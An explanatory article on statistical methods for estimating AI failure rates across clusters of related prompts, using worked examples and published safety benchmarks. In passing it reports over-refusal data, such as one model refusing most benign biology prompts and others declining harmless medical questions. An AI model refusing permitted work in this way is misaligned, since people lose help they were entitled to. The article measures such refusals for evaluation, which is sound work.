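# Estimating AI failure rates across groups of related prompts from sparse data

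## What is a prompt cluster's failure rate, and why is it hard to measure?

An AI model's failure rate is the share of its responses that go wrong in a way the evaluator defined beforehand. Evaluators of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually measure it by sending a model a fixed set of prompts and having a person or a second model mark each response as a failure or not. Depending on the test, a failure might be refusing a harmless medical question or complying with a request for help in building a weapon.

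A model that refuses 1% of harmless requests may spread those refusals across all topics, or it may refuse nearly every question about one drug. The overall rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so evaluators sort prompts into clusters that they expect the model to handle similarly, such as questions on one topic, requests built from one template, or paraphrases of a single request. A cluster's failure rate is the probability that a response to one of its prompts is a failure. This rate is hard to estimate because sorting leaves few responses per cluster and good models seldom fail. Responses within a cluster also resemble one another, so ten of them may carry little more information than two or three unrelated ones.

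### Clusters, prompts and responses

A response is one output to one prompt. The same prompt can produce different responses because models normally pick each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates (a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is). Failure rates also differ between clusters and between prompts in the same cluster, and a single prompt may fail on one attempt and not on the next.

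In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sampled all three levels when they measured how often 19 models refuse biological research prompts. They wrote 47 bundles of three prompts. Each bundle poses one protein-design task for a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target. Every model answered every prompt five times, giving 705 responses per model. An analyst could group these prompts into clusters by bundle, by type of task or by level of risk. No statistical rule determines the choice, which depends on which prompts the analyst has reason to think share a failure rate.

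Studies differ on how consistently a model responds to the same prompt. Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, asked four models for deliberately fallacious arguments, five times per prompt. GPT-5.5 refused all five times on 48.4% of the prompts and never on 44.1%, so its responses were mixed on only 7.5%. But *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites work by Larsen (2025) in which models frequently switched between refusing and complying on the same harmful prompt. Both findings can hold if most prompts lie far from the point where a model starts to refuse, and some test sets contain more prompts near that point than others.

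Wording also affects how a model responds, even when the meaning stays the same. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a corpus of 10,000 prompts in paraphrase clusters to catch models that refuse one phrasing of a request and accept another.

A cluster of ten prompts with a 50% failure rate could contain five prompts that always fail and five that never do, or ten prompts that each fail half the time. An evaluator who collects one response per prompt cannot distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to a developer trying to fix the problem.

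### Four kinds of sparse data

People call evaluation data "sparse" for four different reasons, and the cure for one does nothing for the others.

- **Few responses per prompt.** The evaluator cannot separate an erratic prompt from a consistently bad one.
- **Few prompts per cluster.** The cluster's estimate then rests on which prompts somebody happened to write. With three prompts in a bundle, a hundred more responses to the same three would not help much.
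- **Few clusters.** This limits what anyone can learn about how much clusters differ, however large each one is. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety evaluation of models that call software tools, analysed 174,928 observations from 27 models, treated each model as a cluster for its standard errors, and still described its confidence intervals as approximate.
- **Few failures.** The same analysis left out three further models because none of them had produced a single harmful outcome.

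The last shortage is of failures within each subgroup, and it gets worse as models improve. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, collected 400 responses per language from each of four models on open-ended medical questions, or 3,600 responses per model. It counted a refusal only when the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information. GPT-4o refused 16 times (0.44%), GPT-5.4 twice (0.06%), o4-mini once (0.03%) and Gemini-3-Flash never.

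Splitting these results by language leaves 29 of the 36 combinations of model and language with no refusals. Eight of GPT-4o's sixteen refusals are in Zulu, six are in Swahili, and one each is in Chinese and Thai, so its refusal rate is 2.0% in Zulu but under 0.5% overall. Splitting the results further by question source would make the rates nearly impossible to measure, because the three sources supply 40, 160 and 200 of the 400 questions, and the smallest observable rate above zero in a group of 40 is 2.5%.

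Observing no refusals also doesn't show that a model's true refusal rate is zero. If the rate in a language were one in 400, then 400 independent responses would contain no refusal about 37% of the time. So GPT-4o's zero refusals in German and one in Thai are not evidence that its refusal rates in the two languages differ.

### Which failure rate?

Statisticians call the exact quantity that an analysis sets out to estimate its estimand. A clustered evaluation offers several, and reports often leave the reader to guess which one they mean:

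- the failure rate on these exact prompts, as if the model had answered each of them endlessly;
- the failure rate over similar prompts that nobody has yet written;
- the failure rate of one cluster, which again may refer to its listed prompts or to others like them;
- the average over clusters, with each cluster counting equally or in proportion to its size.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) gave names to part of this list in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of test items, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. A failure rate is one minus an accuracy, so the same distinction applies to failure rates.

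Suppose that, of 100 unrelated prompts, ten always fail and ninety never do. One response to each prompt gives the exact benchmark failure rate, 10%. The generalized rate remains uncertain, because another 100 prompts of the same sort might include seven that always fail, or fourteen. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 100, or 3 percentage points, and more responses to the same prompts won't reduce it. If every prompt instead fails on a random tenth of attempts, ten responses to each prompt reduce the standard error of both rates to about 0.95 percentage points.

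This is why intervals for the generalized figure are wider: they also have to cover the luck of which prompts got in. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy and not in generalized accuracy. (The publication also fits regression models that estimate the generalized figure more precisely, at the price of more assumptions.)

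The benchmark rate is the right target for checking whether an update broke anything on a known list of prompts. Most safety claims need the generalized rate, since users will not type the benchmark's prompts. The weak point of the generalized rate is the word "similar". Someone usually picked the prompts by hand, often because they looked likely to cause trouble, but the calculation treats them as a random sample from a larger population.

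Weighting can move the answer more than any of this. Suppose that an evaluator has two clusters:

| Cluster | Responses | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| B | 20 | 8 | 40% |

Pooling all 100 responses gives a failure rate of 12%, while averaging the two cluster rates equally gives 22.5%. If cluster B's topic made up only 1% of what real users ask, weighting by use would give 5.35%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The pooled figure is the least useful when cluster sizes only reflect how many prompts someone had time to write.

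The same problem arises in medical trials that assign whole hospitals or clinics to a treatment. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, distinguish the average effect over participants from the average effect over clusters. The two can differ when outcomes or treatment effects depend on cluster size, and an analysis designed to estimate one may then be biased for the other. AI evaluations use both kinds of weighting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) weights questions equally in its main analysis and by number of responses as a check, which seems sensible. HealMed pools the 400 responses to calculate refusal rates, but its quality scores give the three question sources equal weight, so a question from the source with 40 questions counts five times as much as one from the source with 200.

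### Odds, log-odds and correlation

Percentages are awkward for comparing clusters when failures are rare. An increase of three percentage points barely changes a failure rate of 50% but quadruples a rate of 1%, and a 1% rate can't fall by three points. Regression models for yes-or-no outcomes therefore work with odds. If p is the probability of failure, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A failure rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.20 and 2% has −3.89. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.72, which raises a 50% failure rate to 73% but a 2% rate to only 5.3%.

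Prompts can differ greatly in their log-odds of failure. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of factual errors and overconfidence, estimated a standard deviation of 2.8 in log-odds between its test items. If a typical item fails 10% of the time, an item one standard deviation harder would fail about 65% of the time, and an item one standard deviation easier would fail about 0.7% of the time.

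The log-odds scale is a problem for clusters with no observed failures, because their observed odds are zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This applies to 29 of the 36 combinations in HealMed.

The resemblance between responses needs a number as well. The intraclass correlation is the correlation between the outcomes of two responses from the same cluster. With p as the overall failure rate,

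intraclass correlation = (probability that both fail − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The correlation would be 0 if responses were independent, since both would then fail with probability p², and 1 if responses from the same cluster always shared one outcome. The same formula applies to responses to a single prompt, with the prompt replacing the cluster. Kanke's counts for GPT-5.5 imply a correlation of about 0.93 between two responses to one prompt, so the fourth and fifth attempts added almost no information to the first. The correlation also determines the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimated rate.

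### A running example

We will use a small invented data set to compare methods. An evaluator tests a model on 20 topics, writes five harmless prompts for each, and collects one response per prompt. The model refuses 10 of the 100 prompts.

| Failures in the cluster | Number of clusters | Responses | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 70 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
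| Total | 20 | 100 | 10 |

The clusters are the same size, so pooling the responses and weighting the clusters equally both give an average failure rate of 10%. The observed cluster rates range from 0% to 60%, but all of them are unreliable. A cluster with a true rate of 20%, double the average, would still show no failures in five independent responses about a third of the time.

Do the clusters differ at all? If all 100 responses failed independently with probability 10%, one would expect about 11.8 clusters with no failures, 6.6 with one, 1.5 with two and 0.2 with three or more. The actual failures bunch together somewhat more than that. Each cluster of five contains ten pairs of responses, which makes 200 pairs, and in five of these both responses failed. That is 2.5% of pairs, against the 1% that independence would produce, and the formula gives an intraclass correlation of (0.025 −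 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.17. (The common formula based on analysis of variance gives 0.18.)

That estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data. It would drop to 0.06 if one failure in the cluster with three had instead occurred in a cluster with none. Because each prompt has only one response, we also can't tell whether the refusals within a topic came from a few bad prompts or from chance.

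### When the labels are wrong

So far every "failure" has been a real one. In practice a grader, often another language model, assigns the labels, and it makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of true failures that it catches. Its specificity is the share of non-failures that it correctly passes. The rate that an evaluator sees is

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

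Suppose the true failure rate is 2%, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 2% of the other responses. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98, or about 3.8%. This is nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the flagged responses are fine. If the true rate were 20%, the same grader would give 19.6%, which is close to correct. False alarms distort low failure rates most because they come from the responses that didn't fail, which make up 98% of the total in the first case.

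Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the general pattern: an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the grader above the crossover lies at about 17%. They also recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which solves the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

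For an apparent failure rate of 3.8% (3.76% before rounding), the formula gives a true rate of 2%. But it requires accurate estimates of the grader's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4 against 164 labelled pairs on a different task, judging whether two items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. Its sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity 91 out of 94. With those error rates, a true failure rate of 2% would appear as 4.9%. But the specificity estimate is based on only three mistakes, and with two or four instead, the apparent rate would have been 3.8% or 5.9%.

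The problem is worse when the apparent rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders that miss most failures, argues that a reported 0% cannot bound the true rate without independent human labels. Adding a second grader does not solve this. Kanke's two graders agreed on 98.9% of refusal labels, but the remaining 1.1% exceeds every model's overall refusal rate in HealMed, and Kanke notes that agreement shows consistency, not correctness. Asking one grader repeatedly helps even less. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten ratings per item from seven models and found that, on the balanced half of their benchmark, the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

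Grading errors are an extra danger for clusters because they can concentrate in one topic. A grader that misjudges a topic would produce a run of false failures there, which would look like a cluster with a high failure rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) allows each item its own error rates and warns that a correction based on a validation set chosen for convenience goes wrong when errors concentrate in certain content. In the running example, the grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would on average miss one of the ten real failures and add 1.8 false ones, enough to change which clusters look worrying. The calculations that follow assume correct labels.

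## How much can counts and standard errors show without a model?

Failure counts alone give a usable estimate of the overall failure rate if the standard error allows for clustering and the study has enough clusters. They are much less informative about any single cluster. In the running example, the overall rate of 10% has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points, but an interval for the topic with three failures in five responses can be 80 percentage points wide.

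### One cluster with five responses

The coverage of a confidence interval procedure is the share of repeated studies in which its interval contains the true rate. A 95% confidence interval should have 95% coverage, but with five responses, the coverage of the textbook procedure can fall far below that.

That procedure gives the Wald interval. For x failures in n responses, the observed rate is p̂ = x/n and the interval is

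p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The formula estimates sampling error from the observed rate. With no failures in five responses, p̂ is zero, so the square root is also zero and the interval is the single point 0%, with no allowance for sampling error.

In 1927 Edwin Wilson proposed working from the true rate instead. If the true rate were θ, the standard error would be √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Wilson's interval contains every θ that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of p̂. Squaring that condition gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

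(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

The midpoint is (x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), which is the failure rate after adding about two failures and two non-failures to the data. With no failures, the upper end is z²/(n + z²), or 43% for five responses.

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 interval, which statisticians call exact, uses binomial probabilities directly. If x failures are observed, the upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which x or more would. For no failures in five trials, solving (1 − θ)⁵ = 0.025 gives an upper end of 52%.

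| Failures in five responses | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% | 0% to 52% |
| 1 | −15% to 55% | 4% to 62% | 0.5% to 72% |
| 2 | −3% to 83% | 12% to 77% | 5% to 85% |
| 3 | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% | 15% to 95% |

Suppose a topic's true failure rate is 10%. The Wald interval contains that rate only if the topic has one or two failures, which happens 40% of the time. Wilson's interval contains it 92% of the time and the exact interval 99%. The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

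All three formulas assume independent responses. That assumption is reasonable for one topic with one response per prompt, because responses in the running example are correlated through differences in rates between topics, and the rate within a single topic is fixed. It would not be reasonable for five attempts at the same prompt.

Three failures in five responses are weak evidence that the worst topic is unusually bad. The exact interval for its failure rate starts at 15%, above the overall rate of 10%, but the evaluator picked this topic because its rate was the highest of 20. If every topic had a true rate of 10%, at least one of the 20 would show three or more failures about 16% of the time. Comparing the worst topic directly with one that had no failures in five responses gives a p-value of 0.17 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts. An evaluator would need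 73 responses without a failure to bring Wilson's upper limit for a single topic down to 5%, and 1,460 to do so for all 20.

### The overall rate

Pooling the topics makes the interval narrower, but now the correlation within topics matters. Suppose that each cluster has m responses, that each response fails with probability p, and that any two responses in a cluster have correlation ρ. The number of failures in a cluster is a sum of m yes-or-no outcomes. Its variance therefore contains m variances of p(1 − p) each, plus m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p) each:

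variance of a cluster's failures = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the clusters are independent of one another, their variances add up. Dividing by the square of the total number of responses, n, gives

variance of the overall rate = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would be equally informative.

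An analyst can use this idea without knowing ρ. To compute the cluster-robust standard error, the analyst subtracts the number of failures expected at the overall rate from each cluster's actual number, squares the differences, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by n. Any pattern of correlation inside a cluster shows up in that cluster's total, so the formula needs no assumption about that pattern.

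In the running example, the overall rate of 10% implies an expected 0.5 failures per topic. The 14 topics with no failures fall short of this by 0.5, three topics exceed it by 0.5, two by 1.5 and one by 2.5. The squared differences add up to 3.5 + 0.75 + 4.5 + 6.25 = 15, so the standard error is √15/100, or 3.9 percentage points. The naive formula, which treats all 100 responses as independent, gives 3.0. The ratio of the two variances is 15/9, so the design effect is 5/3, which matches the earlier correlation of 1/6. The 100 responses therefore give about as much precision as 60 independent ones.

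Many analysts also multiply the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, because deviations from a rate fitted to the same data are slightly too small. This raises the standard error to 4.0 points.

We can also use the counts to test whether failure rates differ between topics at all. Randomly shuffling the ten failures among the 100 responses produces at least as many pairs of failures in the same topic as the actual data only 2.6% of the time. That is fair evidence that the topics differ, but it's as fragile as the estimated correlation, because moving one failure from the worst topic to a topic with none raises the 2.6% to 24%.

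### Estimating equations and the cluster bootstrap

Generalized estimating equations, which Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger introduced in 1986, extend the cluster-robust standard error to regression. The analyst chooses a formula for the average failure rate, usually a logistic regression, and guesses the correlation within clusters. The method finds the coefficients that make the weighted differences between actual and predicted failures sum to zero. It then computes standard errors from cluster totals as above, so they remain valid in large studies even if the guess was wrong.

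With no predictors and equal cluster sizes, the estimate is the pooled rate of 10%. The standard error on the log-odds scale is 0.0387/0.09, or 0.43. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors on that scale and converting back to percentages gives an interval from 4.6% to 20.5%. The interval can't fall below zero and extends further above the estimate than below it, which suits a low rate.

When clusters differ in size, the working correlation affects the estimate as well as its precision. If the working correlation is ρ for every pair of responses within a cluster, the method gives the average of a cluster with m responses a weight of m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). A working correlation of 0 weights clusters by their number of responses, and a correlation of 1 weights them equally. For the earlier clusters A and B, where these two weightings gave 12% and 22.5%, a working correlation of 1/6 gives 21.1%.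 This software setting can therefore nearly double the reported failure rate. An evaluator who wants the pooled rate should set the working correlation to zero and account for clustering in the standard errors.

The cluster bootstrap estimates the standard error by resampling instead of using a formula. A computer draws 20 topics at random from the 20 in the study, allowing repeats, and keeps all five responses for each topic drawn. It computes the failure rate in this new data set, then repeats both steps thousands of times. The standard deviation of these rates is the standard error, which in this example is again 3.9 points. The middle 95% of the rates run from 3% to 18%. Resampling individual responses instead would break up the topics and reproduce the naive standard error of 3.0 points.

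### Too few clusters

All of these methods estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the study, so they need many clusters, and extra responses within clusters can't make up for having too few. The economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller warned in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (2015) that with few clusters, standard errors tend to be too small and false positives too common. "Few" can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50 depending on the data, even when the clusters are the same size.

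The running example shows why. The single topic with three failures contributes 6.25 of the 15 in the sum of squares. If the evaluator had not thought of that topic, the other 19 would have given a failure rate of 7.4% with a standard error of 3.1 points. A study that happens to miss the topics with high failure rates therefore underestimates both the failure rate and its own uncertainty.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all five responses fail in a tenth of topics and none fail in the rest. A study of 20 topics would include no failing topic 12% of the time, and would then report a failure rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. The cluster-robust interval covers the true rate in only about 88% of studies, and multiplying the standard error by a constant doesn't widen the interval in studies where the standard error is zero.

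A partial remedy is to replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.09 for 20 clusters. Another is to put the effective sample size of 60 into Wilson's formula. The running example gives:

| Method | 95% interval for the overall rate |
|---|---|
| Wald, treating responses as independent | 4.1% to 15.9% |
| Wilson, treating responses as independent | 5.5% to 17.4% |
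| Cluster-robust, ±1.96 standard errors | 2.4% to 17.6% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 3% to 18% |
| Wilson with an effective sample size of 60 | 4.7% to 20.1% |
| Estimating equations on the log-odds scale | 4.6% to 20.5% |
| The same, with G/(G − 1) and the t value | 4.2% to 21.9% |

The highest upper limit is probably the safest to report here. The two cluster-based methods with symmetric or nearly symmetric intervals have upper limits of 2.4% and 3%, which are too low, and their intervals also include some implausibly low rates.

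### Advice for AI evaluations, and its critics

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is a good starting point for evaluators. Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, aims to estimate generalized accuracy and recommends reporting a standard error with every score, using cluster-robust standard errors when questions come in related groups.

The correction can be large. In real results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and by 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which poses 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. MGSM's 2,500 questions therefore give only about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

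Miller also recommends asking each question several times to reduce the noise from random responses, then computing the standard error from the question averages. How much this helps depends on how consistently the model responds. In Miller's worked example, question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so two answers to the same question have a correlation of 1/3. Going from one answer per question to five then cuts the variance by 53%. In Kanke's data for GPT-5.5, where the correlation was about 0.93, the same change would cut the variance by less than 6%. Lowering the model's temperature is not a good substitute for repeated sampling, because it changes the behaviour under test. Miller shows that it can also triple the smallest attainable variance, because questions the model sometimes passes become questions it always passes or always fails.

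To compare two models on the same prompts, Miller advises subtracting one model's outcome from the other's on each prompt and analysing the differences. If both models tend to fail on the same prompts, that shared difficulty cancels out. The cluster-robust formula still applies, with differences in place of failures. This is the right approach for checking whether an update has raised a failure rate, because the two models' separate intervals can overlap even when the paired difference is clearly not zero.

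Miller's intervals rest on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many tests of current models have too few questions for this approximation to hold. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this five times. Even with 100 independent questions, the nominal 95% interval based on the theorem covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also covered it too rarely. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval that started by treating every rate as equally likely both came close to their target coverage.

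The average coverage of 92.5% overstates how well the Wald interval works for safety evaluations, because it includes the middling success rates where the normal approximation is best. At a true failure rate of 2%, 100 independent responses contain no failures 13% of the time, and the interval's coverage is about 87%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions. At small sample sizes, neither the naive nor the cluster-robust interval reached its stated coverage. Only a Bayesian beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution, reached it at every size. Bowyer and colleagues conclude that evaluators should prefer the Bayesian method, but the comparison favours it in two ways.

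The simulated data came from the same model and priors that the Bayesian method assumed. When those match, a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average by construction, so the result mainly confirms that the computation works. In other tests with mismatched priors, Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the central-limit intervals. This is reassuring, but those intervals did so badly that matching them is a modest standard.

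Results within each simulated cluster were also unusually uniform. The chosen distributions imply a within-cluster correlation above 0.59 in half of the simulated benchmarks, and one as low as the running example's 0.17 in fewer than 1%. Strong correlation makes the number of clusters matter more and makes cluster-robust errors less reliable. The comparison also used the plain formula with 1.96 for the cluster-robust interval. Wilson's formula with an effective sample size might have done better, but Bowyer and colleagues did not try it. They argue convincingly against the plain cluster-robust interval in small studies, but less convincingly that only a Bayesian model is adequate.

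Independent simulations support the point about Wilson's interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations. To select its defaults, Arawjo simulated pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of rate and sample size.

| Method | Coverage, 15 responses | Coverage, 100 responses | Worst single combination |
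|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% | 90.8% |

The bootstrap does no better than the Wald interval because both shrink to a single point when every response has the same outcome. At a true failure rate of 2%, ten responses contain no failure 82% of the time. Resampling ten passes can only produce passes, so the bootstrap interval is then exactly 0%. Arawjo found a milder problem when drawing small samples from real benchmark results. Wald coverage was 84.9% with 15 responses, though Wilson's interval still did better. The paper advises strongly against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 responses.

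These single-rate simulations used independent responses, so they don't test the cluster bootstrap directly. The cluster bootstrap has the same weakness, but its sample size is the number of clusters, so 20 topics are a small sample even if each contains a thousand prompts. The package also reports no statistics for fewer than 15 responses. It would therefore give no intervals for individual topics in the running example, which have five responses each, and five is arguably too few to support an interval.

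### What RefusalBench's standard errors allow for

RefusalBench, the biological research benchmark described earlier, shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a cluster. Weidener and colleagues used logistic regression to compare refusals by Anthropic's models with refusals by all the others, adjusting for task type and risk level. The odds of refusal were 21 times higher for Anthropic's models, with a 95% interval of 14.6 to 30.3 when standard errors were clustered by prompt.

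They justified this choice by reporting an intraclass correlation of about 0.022 for prompts. They took this to mean that cluster-robust standard errors were sufficient and a full mixed-effects model was unnecessary. But cluster-robust standard errors allow for any correlation, provided there are enough clusters of the right kind.

The figure of 0.022 is also hard to interpret. The methods section gives no formula for it, and the paper's own mixed-effects model suggests a much larger value. That model estimated a variance in log-odds of 0.85 between prompts and 2.70 between models. A common way to convert such variances into a correlation is to assume that each response has a hidden continuous score and is a refusal when the score passes a threshold. The variation in the score that remains after the prompt and model effects has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The correlation between two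 models' scores on the same prompt is then 0.85/(0.85 + 2.70 + 3.29), or about 0.12.

Part of the gap comes from the difference between hidden scores and actual outcomes. With a single source of variation σ², the correlation between hidden scores is σ²/(σ² + π²/3) at every failure rate, which is 0.11 for a variance of 0.4. The correlation between yes-or-no outcomes would be about 0.09 at an average failure rate of 50%, but only 0.02 at 5%, because most clusters then have failure rates close to zero. Eleven of RefusalBench's 19 models refused fewer than 10% of prompts, so this reduction affects much of the data.

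The regression's adjustment for risk and task probably explains some of the rest. Refusal rates were 20.0%, 33.6% and 41.8% at the three levels of risk, and those differences alone would produce a correlation of nearly 0.04 between responses to the same prompt. The figure of 0.022 is too low to describe the raw outcomes, so it is presumably the correlation that remains after adjustment.

Even a correlation of 0.022 matters here because the clusters are large. The regression used 12,684 responses to 141 prompts, or about 90 per prompt. The design effect for an overall refusal rate would be 1 + 89 × 0.022, or nearly 3, making the data equivalent to about 4,300 independent responses. The running example has a correlation almost eight times as high, but its design effect is only 1.7 because each cluster has just five responses.

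The comparison between companies, however, needs standard errors clustered by model rather than by prompt. Every model answered the same prompts, so differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel. But all of a model's responses come from the same company, and they resemble each other. Weidener and colleagues therefore refitted the regression with generalized estimating equations clustered by model. The estimate stayed at 21, but the interval widened to between 5.7 and 77.6. They rightly call this wider interval "the honest answer to the unit-of-analysis question". If anything, it is still too narrow, since it rests on 18 models, only four of them from Anthropic.

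The intervals for individual models have a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the benign prompts, with a reported Wilson interval from 70.8% to 81.6%. That calculation treats the 235 responses as independent, but they are five attempts at each of 47 prompts. If the five attempts always agreed, the effective sample size would be 47 and the interval would run from about 63% to 86%. The correct width is somewhere between the two, and would be close to the wider one for a model that repeats its answers as consistently as GPT-5.5 did in Kanke's results.

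### No failures at all

A study with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were θ, n independent responses would contain no failure with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for θ gives a one-sided 95% bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. For 100 independent responses the bound is 3.0%.

With clustered responses, the usual shortcut is to replace n with the effective sample size. Suppose the running example had produced no failures. With the same correlation of 1/6, its 100 responses would count as 60 independent ones, and the upper bound would be 4.9%. If all responses on a topic always had the same outcome, they would count as 20, one per topic, and the bound would be 14%. The shortcut is approximate because the chance of seeing no failures depends on how the topics' failure rates are distributed as well as on their correlation.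 For instance, a beta-binomial model with a correlation of 1/6 gives a bound of 4.0% instead of 4.9%.

RefusalBench includes 15 plainly harmful requests that any model should refuse, with five attempts at each. Seven models refused all 75 times. For each of these models, Weidener and colleagues report a 95% interval for the refusal rate that starts at 95.1%, just above the 95% they expect of a well-aligned model. But if the five attempts at each request always agree, the 75 responses carry no more information than 15 would, and the same formula with 15 responses gives a lower limit of 80%.

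An evaluator cannot tell which of these limits is correct from a data set without failures. Every cluster has zero failures, so the cluster-robust standard error is zero, every bootstrap sample has a rate of zero, and the formula for the intraclass correlation becomes zero divided by zero. The evaluator has to take the correlation from other data, such as results from an earlier version of the model or from a harder set of prompts on the same topics that did produce failures. Without such data, the cautious choice is to count clusters instead of responses and report the bound of 14%.

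## How can estimates for small clusters use data from the others?

An evaluator can estimate a small cluster's failure rate more accurately by pulling its observed rate towards the average of all clusters. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it is strongest for clusters with few responses. In the running example, it moves the topic with three failures in five responses from 60% to 35%, and the topics without failures from 0% to 5%. If the method's assumptions hold, the new estimates have about half the average squared error of the raw rates. The main objection is that shrinkage can make a bad cluster look ordinary, as it did with the death rates of small American hospitals.

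### Separate rates, one rate, or a compromise

The raw rates treat every topic as a separate study. They are right on average, but five responses make them very noisy. The opposite policy is to give all 20 topics the overall rate of 10%. That estimate is much steadier, but it assumes the topics don't differ, and the earlier shuffling test gave fair evidence that they do. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two:

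estimate = w × (cluster's own rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate).

Setting w to 1 gives separate rates, and setting it to 0 gives one rate for all.

Suppose the estimate gives weight w to a cluster's observed rate and 1 − w to the overall rate. Let S be the variance of the cluster's observed rate around its true rate, and V the variance of the true rates around the overall rate. The estimate's average squared error is w²S + (1 − w)²V, which is smallest when w = V/(V + S). A cluster's own data should therefore count for more when clusters differ a lot or when the cluster has many responses.

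In the running example, the overall rate p is 10% and the correlation ρ is 1/6. V is ρp(1 − p), or 0.015, and S is (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/5, which also happens to be 0.015. Both extreme policies therefore have a typical error of √0.015, or 12.2 percentage points. The best weight is one half, which reduces the typical error to 8.7 points. (This treats the overall rate and the correlation as known. Estimating them from the same data uses up some of the gain.)

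An analyst can also use the data to choose a pooling policy. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial comparing novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet. It fitted separate and partially pooled models to results on five tasks, and selected a partially pooled model by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts each observation from the rest.

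### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model gives the same weights, along with a probability distribution for each cluster's rate. It assumes that each cluster's true rate θ comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b) and density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). Under this model, the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster is 1/(a + b + 1).

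If a cluster has y failures in n independent responses, the probability of that result is proportional to θ^y × (1 − θ)^(n−y). Bayes' theorem says to multiply the two expressions, which gives

θ^(y+a−1) × (1 − θ)^(n−y+b−1).

This is another beta distribution, Beta(a + y, b + n − y), and its mean is

(y + a)/(n + a + b).

The estimate equals the raw rate the cluster would have with *a* more failures and *b* more non-failures. It gives the cluster's own rate a weight of *n*/(*n* + *a* + *b*), which equals the best weight derived above.

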